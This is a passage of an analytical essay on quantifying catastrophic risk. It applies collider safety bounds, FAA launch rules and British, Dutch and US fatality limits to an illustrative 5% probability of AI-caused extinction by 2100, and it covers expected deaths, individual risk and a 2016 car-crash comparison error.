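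American rocket launches have official limits of the same form. Under section 450.101 of the Federal Aviation Administration's commercial spaceflight rules (FAA, 2021), an operator may launch only if the expected number of public casualties is at most 1 x 10^-4, or one per 10,000 launches, and no member of the public faces more than a 1 x 10^-6 chance of becoming a casualty. The online text of the FAA's *Safety criteria* still had both limits in August 2026. The FAA's *Definitions* counts both serious injuries and deaths as casualties, so a launch that only just meets the limit should cause fewer than 1 x 10^-4 expected deaths. Treating the figure as a limit on deaths makes the rule look more lenient than it is.

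The launch rule also has a safeguard against averaging. One way for an operator to meet its requirements on high-consequence accidents is to show that, if the rocket failed in any foreseeable way during any significant period of the flight, the expected casualties would be no more than 1 x 10^-3. A long, harmless stretch over the ocean therefore can't offset a dangerous few minutes over a city. The calculation assumes that the rocket fails, so making the rocket more reliable doesn't improve the result. The Aerospace Rulemaking Committee (2026), a committee of industry and government, has asked the FAA to replace this test. It objects that spacecraft returning from orbit often have to cross populated land, and fail the test however unlikely they are to break up. Operators can instead equip a vehicle to abort its flight or demonstrate its reliability, but the committee considers both impractical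 for these spacecraft.

Multiplying a limit per event by the number of events in a year gives a yearly risk. Wilde (2014), in *Public Risk Criteria and Rationale for Commercial Launch and Reentry*, slides by an FAA engineer for a space-safety association, equates a limit of 1 x 10^-4 expected casualties per mission with about one casualty in 50 years worldwide, which implies about 200 missions a year. At 1,000 missions a year, each exactly at the limit, there would be one casualty every ten years on average. The FAA has since suggested combining limits for each mission with a yearly "budget" of risk for the whole industry, but the committee's members could not all agree on any approach.

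The same problem would arise if several AI developers each took a 5% gamble. Three independent gambles carry a total risk of 14%, and ten carry 40%. The total is lower if all the gambles depend on the same unknown, whether people can control their systems, because the later gambles partly repeat the first. In either case, limiting the risk of each decision controls the overall risk only if somebody also limits the number of decisions.

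### Upper bounds and the 500-million-year error

A run of launches without a casualty rules out only risks high enough to have made a casualty likely. A rocket company cited past launches when it asked the FAA to relax the limit on individual risk, but the agency refused. It replied in *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) that, with a risk of one in a million and no more than a few thousand launches, one would expect a record without casualties.

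The constant-rate formula shows how much evidence a record without failures provides that the failure rate is low. Under the FAA's guidance, as the Aerospace Rulemaking Committee describes it, an operator would need 87,000 flights without a failure to demonstrate a failure rate of 8 x 10^-6 with 50% confidence. At that rate, 87,000 flights would produce 0.7 failures on average, and the chance of seeing none is e^(-0.7), or about 50%. For 95% confidence, the operator would need about 375,000 flights without a failure. Even then, 8 x 10^-6 would be an upper bound, and the true rate would probably be somewhere below it.

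Physicists had trouble with such a bound in 1999, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven, New York. Some people feared that its collisions could produce a strangelet, a hypothetical particle of nuclear matter that might absorb the atoms around it until it had consumed the Earth. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, looked for natural versions of the experiment. Fast atomic nuclei sometimes collide nearly head-on in space. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the strangelets would end up in newly forming stars and destroy them in supernova-like explosions, and astronomers would see far more explosions than they do.

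From this the physicists calculated that a single collision at RHIC had less than a 1 in 10^19 chance of making a dangerous strangelet. With 2 x 10^10 collisions a year, the risk was under 2 x 10^-9 per year, or 2 x 10^-8 over the planned ten years. They concluded that the collider could run safely for 500 million years.

But a risk of 2 x 10^-9 per year over 500 million years adds up to one expected catastrophe, and the chance of avoiding one for that long is e^(-1), or 37%. As Kent pointed out, the bound is therefore consistent with a high probability of destroying the Earth during those years. At the bound, the probability is 63%. The mistake was to treat the average waiting time for a disaster as a period of safety. In the running example, the same mistake would be to say that humanity is safe for 1,440 years, when the chance of extinction over that time is also 63%. At the bound, the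 collider could run for 500 years before the total risk reached one in a million.

A second group of physicists, who argued from the survival of the Moon, called their bounds comfortable when the weakest was about 1 in 10,000 over ten years. Kent suggests they may have been misled by how strongly the Moon's survival counts against a near-certain catastrophe at RHIC. If a catastrophe were nearly certain, cosmic rays should have created some 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and its chance of surviving would be e^(-10,000), which is practically zero. But if the chance of a catastrophe were 1 in 10,000, the expected number of strangelets would be one and the Moon's chance of surviving would be 37%, so its survival is hardly any evidence against a risk of that size. The group later withdrew its reassuring comments and tightened the weakest bound to about 1 in 100,000.

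Dar and colleagues deliberately made assumptions that exaggerated the danger and said that they were not estimating the risk, so the figure of 1 in 50 million does not mean that physicists thought RHIC was that likely to destroy the Earth. If the standard theory is correct, the risk was zero. The error about 500 million years did not change the ten-year bound, but it made the bound sound far more reassuring than it was.

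Kent, who also converted the bound into expected deaths, proposes that anyone relying on a bound alone should ask whether they would go ahead if the true risk were as high as the bound. If not, they need a further argument, such as a theoretical reason to think that strangelets can't form. This test is demanding, because a weak bound may reflect a shortage of data rather than any real danger. But it makes those who want to run the experiment responsible for finding a better argument.

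The 5% in the running example is an estimate, so its annual rate is an estimate too. Some published AI figures are bounds, and they remain bounds after conversion. Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" within ten years becomes a rate of more than 0.0105 per year. The researchers' mean of 14.4% over a hundred years covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so it gives an extinction rate of at most 0.0016 per year. Both are bounds on what people believe, and the true risk could lie on either side of them, whereas the collider bound limits the risk itself if its assumptions hold.

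## Expected deaths

In the running example, a 5% probability of extinction in a population of 8.3 billion gives 415 million expected deaths over the 74 years. The yearly figure, called the potential loss of life, is the population multiplied by the annual rate. That rate is 6.93 x 10^-4 to three significant figures, so the expected toll in 2027 is about 5.8 million.

Seventy-four years at 5.8 million expected deaths a year would total about 426 million, slightly more than 415 million. The totals differ because extinction can happen only once. An extinction can kill people in 2100 only if none has happened earlier, and there is a 5% chance that one will have happened by then. As of 2027, the expected number of deaths in 2100 is therefore about 5.5 million, if the population stays at 8.3 billion.

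About 63.1 million people a year die from all causes, according to IndexMundi's *World Deaths Clock*, which uses United Nations projections. Expected deaths in the first year of the running example would add about 9% to that. They are nearly five times the number of road deaths, which the World Health Organization puts at roughly 1.2 million a year. If all the risk falls between 2031 and 2040, expected deaths are more than 40 million a year in that decade, about two-thirds of current annual deaths. They are zero in every other year, and the total is still 415 million.

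The share of all deaths is a poor measure of extinction risk over long periods, because the number of deaths depends heavily on how old people are. An older population has more deaths per 1,000 people even if the risk at each age is the same, as Our World in Data's *Death rate* (2024) explains. The UN expects yearly deaths to rise from 62.4 million in 2024 to 122.9 million in 2100, according to StatisticsTimes' *World death and birth rate* (2024). If humanity survives until 2100 and the yearly chance of extinction stays the same, the larger population projected for that year gives about 7.1 million expected deaths from extinction. This is under 6% of all deaths, compared with 9% in 2027.

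### Today's population or the population at the time

Anyone alive today who is still living in 2095 will be in their late sixties or older, so most of the people who would die in an extinction that decade have not been born yet. The number by which to multiply the probability of extinction therefore depends on whose deaths one wants to count.

The number of people an extinction would kill depends on the population at the time. The United Nations (2024) projects that the population will grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall slightly to 10.2 billion by 2100. An extinction at the peak would therefore kill about two billion more people than one today. If the yearly rate is constant and the population changes linearly between these figures, the average population over the horizon is about 9.5 billion, and the expected deaths rise to about 475 million.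 The UN's full curve would give a slightly higher figure because the population grows fastest in the early decades.

Counting only people alive now gives a smaller number, since most of them will die of something else before 2100. Suppose, as a rough simplification, that today's 8.3 billion people would otherwise die at an even rate over the next 90 years. They would then account for about 250 million of the 475 million expected deaths, and people born from now on would account for the rest, almost half.

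The figure of 415 million is the expected number of deaths if the 5% applies to a population the size of today's. It is not an exact answer to either question, but it is a reasonable approximation for a danger in the next decade or two. A comparison with a yearly limit should use the population in the year concerned, because a limit on a chemical works also protects neighbours born after the works was approved. That population includes people born between now and then, but none of these figures include people who would never be born because of an extinction.

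Changes in population projections affect expected deaths much less than disagreement about the probability of extinction, on which experts differ by factors of ten or more. In 2019 the UN expected 10.9 billion people in 2100 and continued growth. According to Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024), the UN's 2022 projections put the peak at 10.4 billion in 2086, and its 2024 projections put it at just under 10.3 billion in 2084. Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026) still gave 10.3 billion in July 2026. The UN's summary of *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the probability of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. Over that decade, the projection for 2100 fell by 700 million people. If the whole 5% risk fell in 2100, this revision would lower expected deaths by 35 million, about as much as lowering the probability from 5%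 to 4.7%.

### Kent's argument from 120 deaths

Multiplying by the world's population can make a seemingly negligible probability look serious. Adrian Kent used this calculation to criticise the safety case for RHIC, the collider at Brookhaven. Dar and colleagues had put the chance that RHIC would destroy the Earth at under 2 x 10^-8 over ten years. People ignore personal risks of this size, which Kent compared to an American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year. But with 6 billion people alive, the bound allowed up to 120 expected deaths. The weakest bound from a second group of physicists, about 1 in 100,000, allowed up to 60,000.

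Kent argues that the number of expected deaths is a proper measure of how bad the gamble is. Judging a risk requires knowing how bad each outcome is as well as how likely it is, since a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a dollar is better than a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a million. He assumes that a gamble is at least as bad as the average of its outcomes, weighted by probability. He also assumes that each further death harms society at least as much as the one before, so the average harm per death never falls as the toll rises.

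Let c(n) be the cost to society of n deaths. By the first assumption, the cost of the gamble is at least 2 × 10^-8 × c(6 billion). Six billion is 50 million times 120, so by the second assumption c(6 billion) is at least 50 million times c(120). Multiplying 2 × 10^-8 by 50 million gives 1, so the cost of the gamble is at least c(120), which makes it at least as bad as the certain death of 120 people.

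The last premise is a political judgement. Kent thinks it is clear that the collider would not have been authorised if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. He guesses that most people would set the acceptable number below about ten. A risk as high as the bound would therefore have been unacceptable, so the bound alone could not show that the experiment was safe. The risk could be called negligible only if the expected toll were well below one death, which requires a probability far below 1.6 x 10^-10.

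Both of Kent's assumptions about costs set only a minimum, so his argument doesn't require risk aversion. It works even for a person who treats a gamble as exactly as bad as its average outcome and counts the six-billionth death the same as the first. Kent supports the assumptions by noting that people buy insurance even though they lose money on it on average, and that investors demand higher returns for riskier investments. This is evidence about how people treat their own money, and it doesn't show how a society should value lives. Still, rejecting the second assumption means holding that deaths matter less once enough other people have died, which is hard to defend.

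The first assumption is easier to reject. Someone could prefer a gamble that will almost certainly kill nobody to an experiment that will certainly kill 120 people, because they think knowingly sacrificing people is a different kind of wrong from exposing everyone to a tiny risk. If so, part of the outrage at the experiment would come from the certainty of the deaths, and that part would not apply to the collider.

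Changing the example can reduce this difficulty. Suppose the experiment released a little radiation that would cause about 120 fatal cancers across the world, and nobody could ever tell which cancers it had caused. Officials would probably still refuse permission for a physics experiment, but this is less obvious than in the original case. Dutch society, after all, tolerates about 650 traffic deaths a year for a benefit that most of the people at risk share.

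Another objection is that Kent considers the risk of an experiment but not its benefits. He replies that the judgement about 120 certain deaths already allows for the benefits, since people would refuse the experiment despite what physicists might learn from it. That reply works for RHIC, but the judgement may not hold for a technology with larger benefits. In the running example, Kent's assumptions imply that the 5% extinction probability is at least as bad as the certain death of 415 million people over 74 years, but they don't determine what benefits, if any, could justify that many deaths.

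### Is the multiplication absurd?

Alvaro De Rújula, one of the physicists who calculated the bound, led the panel that considered the question for CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Kent reports that De Rújula told New Scientist it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Kent cites the remark as a warning against trusting the risk expertise of scientists whom an institution has chosen to argue for its safety. This warning concerns De Rújula's role and leaves open whether the remark itself can be defended.

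Kent says that the bound of 2 x 10^-8 allows up to 120 expected deaths. This is valid because multiplying an upper bound on the probability of extinction by the population gives an upper bound on expected deaths. It would be wrong to say that the collider would kill 120 people on average, since 2 x 10^-8 was a worst-case bound and not an estimate. The physicists had presented their figure as reassuring in itself, and converting it into expected deaths makes it easier to judge how reassuring it is.

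Expected deaths are worth calculating for dams even though, as with every rare disaster, no single outcome involves the expected number. The same point answers a second possible defence, that no outcome involves 120 deaths because either nobody dies or everyone does.

De Rújula's own paper also suggests that he took the size of the disaster into account. Dar and colleagues first used the Moon's survival to calculate that the chance of destroying the Earth in five years of running was "only" about one in a thousand. They put "only" in quotation marks and went on to look for stronger limits. The same chance of breaking a magnet would have been acceptable, but this risk was too high because of what would be lost. Multiplying the probability by the number of deaths makes that judgement explicit.

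An expected-deaths figure is only as reliable as the probability used to calculate it. Harper's (2008) printed a text about CERN's Large Hadron Collider that multiplied 6 billion people by a 1 to 10% chance of destroying the Earth and so arrived at the largest holocaust in history. The text attributed that probability to CERN, but a safety analysis published that year by the physicists Giddings and Mangano gave no probability and concluded that black holes from the collider posed no significant risk. The arithmetic is correct, but the resulting 60 to 600 million expected deaths are worthless without a sound probability.

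Even a careful calculation may contain a mistake, which matters a great deal when the result is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, repeated Kent's multiplication for the LHC with a population of 6.5 billion and pointed out that a scientific argument gives the probability of disaster only on the condition that the argument is sound. The overall probability is

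P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Dar and colleagues' argument has about 30 steps. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, there is a 0.3% chance of at least one. Suppose the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 if the argument is flawed. The second term is then 3 x 10^-6. With Kent's population, that gives 18,000 expected deaths, 150 times the number implied by the bound. Nobody knows whether 1 in 1,000 is a sensible figure, and Ord and colleagues concede that this term is the hardest to estimate.

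The safety argument did contain a flaw. Nobody can observe the destruction of their own planet, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. Their corrected calculation put the risk from accelerators below 10^-12 per year, or fewer than 0.006 expected deaths a year among 6 billion people. If the new argument is sound, this meets Kent's test for a negligible risk, an expected toll well below one death. But Kent also argues that consistency with British policy on radioactive waste would require a risk far below 10^-15 per year. The possibility of error affects the running example much less, because its 5% risk is already far larger than the probability that a hidden mistake would add.

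Ord and colleagues argue that multiplying tiny probabilities by billions of lives does not rule out every action. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but without a plausible mechanism, they reply, it is just as likely that *not* dropping it would, so the two possibilities cancel. This reasoning works for the pencil, but critics of a collider could name a mechanism, and the argument then depends on how plausible that mechanism is.

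Some people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven preferred to compare the probability with natural risks. Kent puts the risk of extinction by a large asteroid at 10^-9 to 10^-8 per year, or 6 to 60 expected deaths a year among 6 billion people. Under the "asteroid test", an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than about 10^-9 per year. The RHIC bound of 2 x 10^-9 narrowly fails even this test. Kent rejects the test because an unavoidable risk doesn't justify adding an avoidable one. An industry that killed 10,000 people a year against their will could not defend itself by pointing out that far more die of natural causes. The same applies to the 5.8 million expected deaths in the running example, even though they are few compared with the 63 million deaths from other causes.

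### Adding the spread

In the running example, extinction kills everybody in 5% of cases and nobody in the other 95%, so the expected toll of 415 million deaths does not occur in any case. A disease certain to kill 5.6 million people a year for 74 years would have almost the same expected toll, but it would be a very different problem because doctors could study the first victims and governments could change course if the treatment failed. Extinction may have warning signs, but nobody can learn from an earlier year's deaths.

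Dutch engineers have a measure that distinguishes the two. The Technical Advisory Committee on Water Defences, which advised on flood protection in the Netherlands, proposed adding a penalty for uncertainty to the expected deaths. TU Delft gives the rule as

E + kσ ≤ 100β

where E is the expected number of deaths per year across the whole country and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how far the yearly toll typically lies from its average. The committee proposed a value of 3 for k, which sets the strength of the aversion to risk. The limit is 100 deaths a year multiplied by β, a factor that is larger for more voluntary risks.

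For an event that kills N people with a yearly probability p and otherwise kills nobody, the standard deviation is

σ = N × √(p(1 - p))

The two installations each have 0.01 expected deaths a year. The one with a 1 in 100 chance of killing one person has a σ of about 0.1, so E + 3σ is 0.31. The one with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 100 people has a σ of 1, so E + 3σ is 3.01. By this measure, the second is about ten times as bad.

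TU Delft prints the variance, σ², as p(1 - p)N, but the correct formula for these cases is p(1 - p)N². The printed version is correct for N people who run the same risk independently, as drivers roughly do. If each of the 8.3 billion people in the running example faced a separate yearly risk of 6.93 x 10^-4, expected deaths would be 5.8 million a year, with a standard deviation of only about 2,400. Because extinction kills either everyone or no one, σ is actually about 2.2 x 10^8, and E + 3σ is about 6.6 x 10^8. By this measure, the risk of extinction is about 115 times as bad as independent accidents with the same expected deaths.

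The committee set its limit for a country of about 17 million people, and the world has 488 times as many. There are at least three ways to adapt the limit.

| How the Dutch limit is scaled | World limit if β = 1 | Running example exceeds it by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 100 | 6.6 million |
| As if 488 separate countries each ran independent risks at the limit | About 2,200 | 300,000 |
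| In proportion to population | About 49,000 | 13,500 |

Leaving the limit at 100 allows the whole world no more risk than the Netherlands accepts for itself, which is too strict. The middle figure is lower than the proportional one because independent risks partly cancel out. When one country has a bad year, most others don't, so the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of countries.

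Proportional scaling is the most lenient of the three, and it has the advantage that counting only Dutch victims gives the same result without any scaling. A Dutch regulator who did this would calculate about 12,000 expected deaths a year, with a standard deviation of about 450,000. E + 3σ is then 1.35 million, again 13,500 times the limit. For a risk that others impose and that brings no benefit, the committee sets β at 0.01, which makes every factor in the table 100 times as large.

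None of these versions has the authority of the original. The committee derived its limit from Dutch accident statistics, assuming that they reflect what Dutch society accepts. It set a national limit because local risks can add up to a total that society as a whole would reject. That reasoning could be extended to the world, but there is no worldwide equivalent of the judgement behind the figure of 100.

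Most of the excess comes from the choice of k. With k = 0, only the expected deaths count, and the running example exceeds the proportional limit by a factor of about 118 instead of 13,500. The example therefore exceeds the limit even without aversion to large accidents, but that aversion greatly increases the excess. E + 3σ also responds weakly to changes in the probability, because σ depends on the square root of the probability. Lowering the probability from 5% to 0.5% reduces the expected deaths to a tenth, but E + 3σ only to just under a third.

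At the lower end of Kent's range, extinction by asteroid has a probability of 10^-9 per year, which gives about eight expected deaths a year in today's population. Its E + 3σ is nearly 800,000, about 16 times the proportional limit with β = 1. Since even this remote natural hazard exceeds the limit, exceeding it can hardly show by itself that a risk of extinction is unusually high.

The measure breaks down at high probabilities. If extinction this year were certain, σ would be zero and E + 3σ would be 8.3 billion. If its probability were 50%, E would be 4.15 billion and 3σ would be 12.45 billion, for a total twice as high. Any yearly probability between 10% and 100% scores worse than certain extinction, which is absurd. The measure works for floods because their probabilities are far below that range, as is the running example's annual rate. Marcus Williams's conditional estimate of 33% a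 year falls within the range and would score 74% worse than certain extinction.

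## The yearly risk to each person

Individual risk is the yearly probability of an event multiplied by the chance that a given person dies if it happens. Extinction kills everyone, so that chance is 1 and each person's risk equals the yearly probability of extinction. In the running example, that is 6.9 x 10^-4, or about 1 in 1,440 per year.

The risk from industrial hazards varies from place to place. Dutch regulators calculate individual risk for an average, unprotected person who never leaves a particular spot, and draw the results on a map as contours. The contours are roughly circular around a chemical works and follow the flight paths around an airport. In a polder, the risk is highest where the land is lowest. Planners can then keep houses outside a given contour. Extinction risk is the same everywhere, so a map of it would have no contours and nobody could reduce their own risk by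 moving. The average risk is also the highest risk anyone faces, so the result doesn't depend on which group is chosen, unlike the figure for hang-gliding.

Converting an estimate for a "catastrophe" that some people would survive into individual risk requires an assumed death rate. If the 5% by 2100 referred to a catastrophe that kills 30% of the world's people, individual risk would be 6.9 × 10^-4 × 0.3 = 2.1 × 10^-4, or about 1 in 4,800 per year. The answer is the same if 30% of the possible catastrophes kill everyone and the other 70% kill nobody, which is one way to read an estimate that combines extinction with disempowerment. The 1 in 4,800 is an average across people. If half the world's people had a 50% chance of dying in the catastrophe and the other half had a 10% chance, the yearly risk would be about 1 in 2,900 for each person in the first half and 1 in 14,400 for each person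 in the second.

### The limits and where they apply

HSE has two upper limits on the yearly risk of death, both from its work on nuclear power. The limit is 1 in 1,000 for any large category of workers for much of their working lives, with exceptions for a few groups, and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom others impose a risk "in the wider interest of society". HSE calls a yearly risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable for both workers and the public. It points out that people's risk of death from all causes, averaged over a lifetime, is about 1 in 100 per year, so an extra 1 in a million makes very little difference.

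HSE is stricter about new housing near chemical plants, because refusing planning permission costs much less than making an existing site safer. It advises against most housing developments where the individual risk exceeds 1 in 100,000 per year. The Dutch limit for homes and schools near factories is lower still, at 1 in a million per year, a level of risk that HSE regards as broadly acceptable.

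In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the existing risk of accidental death for an average person living near a plant. Americans' risk of accidental death was then about 5 x 10^-4 per year, which puts the goal at about 5 x 10^-7 per year. The risk in the running example is larger than the entire background risk of accidental death.

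| Limit or goal | Yearly risk of death | Running example as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| British limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 | 0.7 |
| British limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 | 7 |
| British advice on new housing near chemical plants | 1 in 100,000 | 69 |
| British "broadly acceptable" level | 1 in a million | 690 |
| Dutch limit for homes and schools near factories | 1 in a million | 690 |
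| US nuclear safety goal | About 1 in 2 million | About 1,400 |

The running example is just within the British limit for workers. HSE's nuclear document lists 1 in 1,000 as the yearly risk for the most exposed groups in industries such as mining. The limit for the public protects everyone outside an AI company, who would run the same risk without being paid for it, even if the company's employees could be said to accept a danger comparable to mining in return for their salaries.

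These multiples use the average rate. If the whole 5% falls between 2031 and 2040, the yearly risk during that decade is 51 times the British limit for the public. For the catastrophe that kills 30% of people, the average risk is about twice that limit. It would meet the limit if the catastrophe killed less than about 14% of people, so whether the risk is within the limit can depend on the assumed share of people killed, which nobody can check.

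A limit may also apply to a single source of risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the British nuclear limits for the public, still 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, as figures per plant. That is reasonable for power stations, since few people live near several of them, but every AI developer exposes the whole world. If ten developers each contributed a tenth of the running example's risk, each would impose about 1 in 14,400 per year and meet the 1 in 10,000 limit, but their combined risk would be about seven times that limit. Anyone comparing AI risk with these limits should therefore say whether they are judging one developer or all of them.

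Other limits apply per hour of exposure. Koessler and colleagues cite an American aviation standard under which failures that prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of at most 1 in a billion per flight-hour. If every such failure killed everyone on board, a passenger who flew 100 hours a year would face a yearly risk of 1 in 10 million at that limit. Extinction could happen at any hour, so the running example's yearly risk is spread over all 8,766 hours of the year. This gives about 8 x 10^-8 per hour, or 80 times the aviation figure. The running example's yearly risk is about 7,000 times the passenger's, but most of that difference comes from the hours the passenger spends on the ground.

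The British upper limits are usually easy to meet. HSE says they "rarely bite" because it based them on the activities that are hardest to control, and most British industries do much better. Hazards that come close to the limits also tend to raise wider public concerns, which often matter more in the decision.

### The Dutch allowance for voluntary risks

The Dutch flood-protection committee whose rule for expected deaths included the factor β also used it to adjust the limit on individual risk:

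IR < β × 10^-4

The 10^-4 per year is the risk of dying in traffic for young men, the group most likely to do so. The committee set β at 1 for driving, raised it for activities that people choose for their own benefit, and lowered it for risks that others impose. TU Delft lists five values, and each leads to a different conclusion about the running example.

| Activity | Voluntary? | Benefit to the person | β | Limit per year | Running example as a multiple |
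|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain climbing | Yes | Direct | 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.07 |
| Motorcycling | Yes | Direct | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.7 |
| Driving a car | Neutral | Direct | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 7 |
| Living with a flood risk | No | Some | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 69 |
| Living near a factory | No | None | 0.01 | 1 in a million | 690 |

The running example would meet the limit only if β were about 7, close to the value for motorcycling. But a motorcyclist can stop riding, while nobody can withdraw from a risk of extinction. The closest match is probably flooding in the Netherlands, where people can't easily avoid the danger but gain something from living in a prosperous delta. With the β for flooding, the risk in the running example would be 69 times the limit.

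Someone who expects AI to cure diseases and make everybody richer could object that "some benefit" greatly understates the gains. The table has no entry for an involuntary risk with a large direct benefit, because β combines choice and benefit in one number and the two rise together in the committee's examples. HSE makes a similar point about benefits, saying that electricity kills a number of people each year but saves many more through lighting, lifts and life-support machines. Raising β to 1 on these grounds would still leave the running example seven times over the limit. Raising it further would require treating exposure to AI as more voluntary than driving.

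The values of β are also poorly supported. The committee inferred the risks people accept from death rates, but a climber may underestimate the danger, and a commuter may drive because there is no bus.

### Lost life expectancy and lifetime risk

Converting a yearly risk of 1 in 1,440 into lost life expectancy can make it easier to picture. TU Delft calculates how much an extra risk, borne every year from birth, shortens an average person's life expectancy of 78.13 years. An extra risk of 10^-3 per year shortens it by 3.16 years, 10^-4 by 117 days, and 10^-6, the Dutch limit for factories, by one day. The loss is almost proportional to the risk, so 1 in 1,440 per year shortens a newborn's life expectancy by about 2.2 years.

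The 2.2 years is an average. A child born in 2027 has roughly a 5% chance of losing a little over 40 years and a 95% chance of losing nothing. The average also depends on when extinction might happen. If all the danger falls between 2031 and 2040, the child would die between the ages of 4 and 13, with about 70 years still to live, and the average loss would rise to about 3.5 years with the probability still at 5%.

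Lifetime risk depends on how long a person would otherwise live. Suppose a 20-year-old has 60 years left and a 70-year-old has 15. At the running example's constant rate, the chance of dying in an extinction is 1 - e^(-0.000693 × 60), or 4.1%, for the younger person and 1.0% for the older one. The younger person loses about 15 months of life on average, and the older one loses about four weeks. If the risk falls entirely between 2031 and 2040, both face the full 5%, because on these assumptions both would otherwise live through the decade.

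The extra risk is a much larger proportion of a young person's existing risk of death than of an older person's. More than thirty years ago, HSE's nuclear document put a British man's chance of dying within a year at about 1 in 1,100 at the age of 20 and 1 in 65 at 60. The running example would raise the first figure by about three-quarters and the second by less than a twentieth. Death rates have fallen since then, so the proportions would be somewhat higher today. The British and Dutch limits do not adjust for age, so an extra risk of 1 in 10,000 counts the same for a student and a pensioner.

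### The car-crash comparison of 2016

A public attempt in 2016 to compare extinction with a familiar danger went wrong. Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, a report for the Global Challenges Foundation, that if a figure from the Stern Review was correct, extinction was over five times as likely as a car crash to kill a typical person. The Atlantic built an article around this comparison. The article's original text, which survives in Naharnet's *Human Extinction isn't that Unlikely*, called it a "startling statistic" about the average American.

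The report gave an American's chance of dying in a car accident as 1 in 9,395 per year, while the Stern figure for extinction was 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000. Extinction kills everyone, so its probability is also each person's risk of dying from it. That risk is about nine times the risk from car accidents, so "more than five times" was, if anything, an understatement.

The problem was the 0.1% annual chance of extinction assumed in the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change. The Review used this figure in deciding how much weight to give to harm in the distant future. It found no ethical reason to count people for less merely because they would live later, but it allowed for the possibility that they would never live. The figure was an input to an economic model, and nobody had estimated it from evidence about wars, asteroids or anything else.

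The risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman traced the error from one text to the next in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016). The body of the report said that the Stern Review had "suggested" 0.1%, which was accurate but easy to misread. A full-page extract in the report called the figure an "estimate", and The Atlantic then presented it without the condition. After a critic on Tumblr explained the mistake, it was acknowledged in an erratum to the report, and The Atlantic changed its article. However, The Atlantic's correction gave the yearly chance of extinction as .01 instead of .001 (0.1%).

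Other outlets made their own errors. *Don't Worry About Car Crashes* (Geier, 2016), an article in Fortune, converted the yearly risk of a fatal crash into a lifetime risk of 1 in 120 and called this 1.2%, although it is about 0.8%. It also described the 9.5% chance of extinction over a century as "annualized", although that figure is the annual risk compounded over 100 years. The comparison's authors had corrected it within days, as Cook (2016) reported in *The end is nigh!*, but in July IEET, an institute for the ethics of technology, published a text that still compared the Stern figure with the risk of a car accident.

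Mehta (2016), in *Atrocious Math Mars Atlantic "Mass Extinction" Article*, objected that the extinction risk was totalled over a century, while most people alive have far less time left than that. The objection is correct about the method. Someone with 40 years left has a 0.4% chance of dying in a crash, and comparing that with the 9.5% risk of extinction over a century makes extinction look 22 times as likely. Over the same 40 years, the assumed extinction risk is 3.9%, still about nine times the risk of dying in a crash. Matching the periods removes the exaggeration, but the comparison still depends on the extinction risk that Stern assumed.

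The mistake weakened the report's main argument, which was that people take precautions against car crashes despite the low odds and should do the same for global catastrophes. That argument works only if a catastrophe is likely enough to justify the precautions, and the Stern figure had seemed to show that it was. Sandman thought the mistake did little damage to the argument, but he was right that such slips are common. In 2004 a health economist at the US Centers for Disease Control put assumptions about a fairly mild flu pandemic into a computer model, and the press reported the resulting 2 to 7.4 million deaths as the agency's prediction.

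The running example could produce the same headline. Using the report's figure for crashes, a risk of 1 in 1,440 per year would make AI about 6.5 times as likely as a car crash to kill an American. The calculation is sound, but the claim is worthless without the words "if the probability of extinction by 2100 is 5%". That 5% is a placeholder, while the road figure comes from counting tens of thousands of deaths every year.

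### One village or the whole world

Individual risk stays the same however many people are exposed, as in TU Delft's example of the fairly safe car. If a dam has a 1 in 1,440 chance each year of bursting and killing all 500 people in the village below, each villager faces the same individual risk as each person in the running example. Both risks are seven times the British limit for the public. But the dam's expected toll is about one death every three years, compared with 5.8 million deaths a year from extinction.

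A regulator who relied on individual risk alone could therefore approve a hazard with a 1 in a million chance each year of killing everyone. The risk to each person would be at the broadly acceptable level, but the expected toll would be 8,300 deaths a year.

Individual limits deliberately leave out the number of people exposed, because their purpose is fairness. In an example from Sandman, one hazard kills 50 people a year scattered across the United States, while another has a 1 in 10 chance of wiping out a neighbourhood of 5,000 within a decade. Both have an expected toll of about 50 deaths a year, but the individual risk is about 1 in 5 million per year for the average American and 1 in 100 per year for people in the neighbourhood. A limit that became more lenient when fewer people were exposed would fail the people it is meant to protect.

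Most people care about what happens to others after they die, so the burst dam and extinction are not equivalent to them, even if they might be to someone who cared only about their own survival. A villager's children may have moved away before the dam bursts, but extinction would kill them too. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) accordingly treat extinction risk and individual mortality as separate quantities in their economic model. They conclude that acknowledging the risk of extinction makes people more impatient, which weakens their incentive to prevent it.

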